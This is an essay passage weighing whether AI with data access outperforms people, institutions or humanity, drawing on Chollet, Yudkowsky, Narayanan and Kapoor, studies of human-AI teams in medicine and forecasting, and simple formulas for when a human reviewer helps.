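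Suppose an AI with access to every hospital record, shop till and restaurant order had worked on the outbreak. The entries in this table are judgements.

| Compared with | The AI's lead | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One person without tools | Enormous | The person knows only that two neighbours are ill |
| One person with the same AI but no special access | Large | Hospitals and shops don't open their records to the public |
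| The Robert Koch Institute of 2011 | Perhaps a week or more | The institute had to collect orders and recipes by hand |
| The institute with the same AI and records | Little or none | Both reach the answer at about the same time |
| Humanity as a whole | None | Humanity includes the institute and everyone else who uses AI |

Only the first comparison makes the popular claim sound obviously right. In the second, both sides have the same model, so they differ only in what they are permitted to do.

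The third is the fairest test of the access argument, because the institute had trained staff, computers and legal powers. A week's lead would have saved lives, but it would have been a lead in only one kind of task, and the AI would still have needed officials to close the farm that grew the sprouts. Most of the lead would also disappear if the institute had the same AI, as a health agency in 2026 could.

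Humanity as a whole is the hardest standard for an AI to exceed. Foresight Institute's *The software of civilization* describes civilisation as a huge network for processing information in which no single person or machine has ever done a significant part of the thinking. To exceed humanity, an AI would have to outperform all the world's laboratories, courts, kitchens and repair shops at once, including those that use AI. Excluding everything people do with AI makes the comparison easier, but it then describes the world before people used AI.

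### Chollet's essay and the chimpanzee reply

François Chollet, whose formula for intelligence counts the experience a system needed, had earlier argued that most human intelligence is outside the brain. He made the case in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), an essay against the idea that an AI could improve itself so fast that it left people far behind. His argument runs roughly as follows:

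1. A brain works only as part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days.
2. A gifted person 10,000 years ago had no writing, little knowledge to draw on and few intellectual challenges, and so could not develop the abilities of a gifted person today.
3. The environment is still the bottleneck. People with extremely high IQs rarely achieve exceptional power over their circumstances.
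4. Human intelligence therefore lies largely in books, computers, mathematics, science and other shared tools.
5. An AI would be one more part of this civilisation and would improve along with it.

If the environment is the bottleneck, a richer environment with every record and sensor should make a mind more capable. This is the conversion premise, so it supports the access argument. But people live in the same environment and should benefit too, which weakens the argument.

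Yudkowsky mainly replies that chimpanzees also depend on their environment, and this "didn't stop humans from being much smarter than chimps." The best chimpanzees have never built a rocket, but nobody infers that humans can't. He thinks the careers of people with high IQs are equally weak evidence about what machines could achieve, because human brains all share one design and differ only slightly in size and quality. A brain that was a hundred times larger and ran a million times faster might achieve things that no human genius has.

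His other example is the board game Go. Human players learn from a large store of recorded games and from stronger players, as Chollet would expect. The program AlphaGo also started from recorded human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given none. It played against itself for three days and became far better than any person.

AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence that a mind can get far without civilisation's store of knowledge. It is also a problem for the access argument, since the program improved after its makers stopped training it on human games. But Go has fixed rules, so a program can produce all the experience it needs by playing against itself. Self-play could not have revealed, for example, that German restaurants were putting contaminated sprouts on salads.

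The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in a blog post on Chollet's essay, took a position between the two. He agreed that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence, and mentioned the rather sad life of the child prodigy William James Sidis. But he thought that a simulated population of average people would speed up science if it was large and fast enough. He disagreed with Chollet's claim that science advances at a steady pace, because discoveries lead to better tools for making discoveries. Physicists use computer simulations, for example, and quantum physics helps engineers build better computers. He expected people to keep speeding up their progress through better tools rather than simulated geniuses. If he is right, an AI has to exceed an $H_1$ that rises as the network improves.

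Towell writes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that Chollet has since compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where little is left to improve past a certain point. Towell thinks this is mostly wrong. Nobody has measured how close human intelligence is to that point, so the comparison can't show how far an AI could exceed it.

### People with AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an influential 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University defend the human side by asking about power instead of intelligence. Modern people have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and technology. Jebari and Lundborg similarly distinguished intelligence from techne.

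On this view, AI is another such technology and should be compared with a person who uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI". They grant that machines are much faster, so a chess player with an engine can hardly do better than to play the engine's moves. But they think few real tasks are like chess. When a job needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part with a narrow system and people stay in charge of the rest.

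They also predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Their reason is that trained people, especially in teams with simple automated tools, are already close to the best anyone can do at both.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 rebuttal, objects that the main claim is true by definition, because if the human side always includes the AI, every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in people. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a similar point with a parody from 2017, in which researchers adapted the usual objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could be larger than a person. One mock argument was that a person standing on a train is larger than the train.

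The objection is partly right. Someone who can always defer to an AI need never do worse than the AI alone, for the same reason that an ideal reasoner never expects to do worse by getting a free thermometer reading. But a real person may overrule the AI at the wrong moment and do worse than the AI would alone. Experiments can therefore test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim.

The rebuttal's best counterexample is predicting the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. Accuracy had stalled at around 40 per cent until Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent, and people had not been limited by speed. Biologists using AlphaFold now predict shapes as well as it does. They choose which protein to study and what to do with the answer.

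Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting looks weaker now than when they made it. Since then, an AI has won the Metaculus Cup, and the Forecasting Research Institute has found that AI systems perform as well as superforecasters on other questions. The prediction could still hold, because matching the best people is not the same as meaningfully outperforming a team of them. But the AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. Someone estimating the limit in 1980 would have based it on television pundits, whom superforecasters later outperformed.

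The rebuttal cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than people in most debates when it had personal information about its opponents. The study measured changes of opinion, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own self-interest, which is harder. For the same reason, they also set aside tests in which people give up a small bonus to charity.

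In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote speech at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) later said that the framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, for example from AI that improves itself. He ended with a vision of "co-superintelligence" between people and AI. Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the research organisation METR has since found Anthropic's models improving at nearly twice their earlier rate, with AI itself probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. This is a step towards the case Narayanan excluded, though not yet a discontinuity.

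A short critique, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, raises a problem with Narayanan's own picture of the future, in which company heads may leave most of their big decisions to AI. Such a company would count as people with AI only in the sense that a ten-year-old who repeats a chess engine's moves counts as a strong player.

### Doctors and GPT-4

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT pooled 106 experiments on teams of humans and AI. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together usually helped when the people were better than the AI, but adding people usually lowered the score when the AI was better. Teaming up typically hurt performance on decisions, such as whether a review was fake, and tended to help with creating text or images. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so the AI in them was much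 weaker than today's.

Medical studies with language models show a similar pattern. In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose patients from written case histories. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, and doctors without it scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with GPT-4 probably gained so little because many treated it as a search engine or discounted answers they disagreed with. In a second trial, published in 2025, 92 doctors had to decide how to treat patients. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, to about the level of GPT-4 alone.

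People without medical training fared much worse. In a study reported in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave nearly 1,300 people descriptions of a medical problem and asked them to work out what was wrong. The language models in the study named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases when they received the full description. People who consulted the same models named one in less than 35 per cent of cases, no better than a group who used their usual sources. Some didn't tell the model about important symptoms, and some didn't recognise the right suggestion when the model made it.

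These results support the asymmetry premise in one respect: the same model performed far better when it worked directly from the information than when it worked through a person. But the researchers had already turned each patient into a clear written case. In a clinic, somebody first has to notice that the patient is limping and ask about the new tablets, and doctors do this well. The models were also from the GPT-4 generation. Newer ones make fewer mistakes and ask better questions, and users have had more practice, so the results would be different now.

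A better division of work can avoid the loss. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with over 100,000 women, AI first sorted the X-ray images by risk. One radiologist then checked the low-risk images and two checked the high-risk ones, instead of the usual two for every image. According to results published in 2025, this method found 29 per cent more cancers than the usual one and reduced radiologists' reading by 44 per cent. The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists were still necessary. Narayanan points out in his slides that radiology jobs are expected to grow for decades, although nobody has identified a skill at which radiologists outperform AI. In 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists.

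People were recently still able to improve AI forecasts. In 2025, researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater reported that, on one set of questions, their AI was less accurate than prediction markets, where people bet on future events. An average of the two was more accurate than the markets alone, so each forecast reflected information or judgement that the other lacked.

It is often hard to tell how much of a research result came from the human and how much from the AI. Williams reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that others have since verified it. How much each contributed matters a great deal here, but a verified proof doesn't show that. It is also hard to tell how much humans contributed when an AI is said to have worked alone. Google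 said that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In a May 2026 post in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues note that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google did not define what counted as human intervention. They still take the experiment as further evidence that agents can work nearly unaided for long periods on some tasks.

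Less well-defined research may still need people. An August 2026 essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* argues that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, but its early evidence comes from two case studies, which are too few to settle the question.

### When a reviewer becomes a cost

A little arithmetic shows why the same reviewer can help a weak AI and harm a strong one. Suppose an AI gets a share $a$ of cases right. A reviewer corrects a share $c$ of its mistakes, but also replaces a share $f$ of its right answers with wrong ones. The change in accuracy is

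$$c(1 - a) - fa$$

and it is positive only while $a$ is below $c/(c+f)$. For a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of the mistakes and spoils 5 per cent of the right answers, that limit is 89 per cent.

| AI alone | AI with the reviewer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | +13 |
| 80% | 84% | +4 |
| 89% | 89% | 0 |
| 95% | 92% | −3 |
| 99% | 94% | −5 |

The reviewer is equally good in every row. In practice $c$ may also fall as models improve, because the mistakes that remain are harder to spot.

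Chess went through all these stages. Kasparov promoted teams of people and computers from 1998, and in a 2005 tournament two amateurs with ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. According to *AI is not normal technology*, the human became useless around 2013.

Averaging does less damage than overruling. Let $\sigma_A$ be the AI's typical error, $\sigma_H$ the person's, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two. If neither is biased, the best weighted average gives the person a positive weight only when

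$$\rho < \frac{\sigma_A}{\sigma_H}$$

If the AI's error is 10, the person's is 20 and the correlation between them is 0.3, the person should get a weight of about 11 per cent, which cuts the error from 10 to 9.8. If a new model brings the AI's error down to 5, the ratio of its error to the person's falls to 0.25. That is below the correlation, so the person's estimate should no longer get any positive weight. This will happen sooner for a forecaster who reads the same news as the AI and makes similar mistakes than for one who has spent the week talking to voters.

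Both formulas assume that the person and the AI answer the same question. People stay useful longer when they do a different task from the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to be specifying what AI should do and checking that it stays under control. They note that anyone who has outsourced software knows how much effort it takes to say exactly what one wants. A reviewer who intervenes only with information that the AI lacks also keeps $f$ close to zero, however good the AI becomes.

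The Robert Koch Institute traced the 2011 outbreak to sprouts by asking chefs what they had put on the plates. The sprouts were a garnish that patients didn't remember and bills didn't list. If restaurants had stored every recipe with the order, an AI could have found the sprouts without asking anyone.
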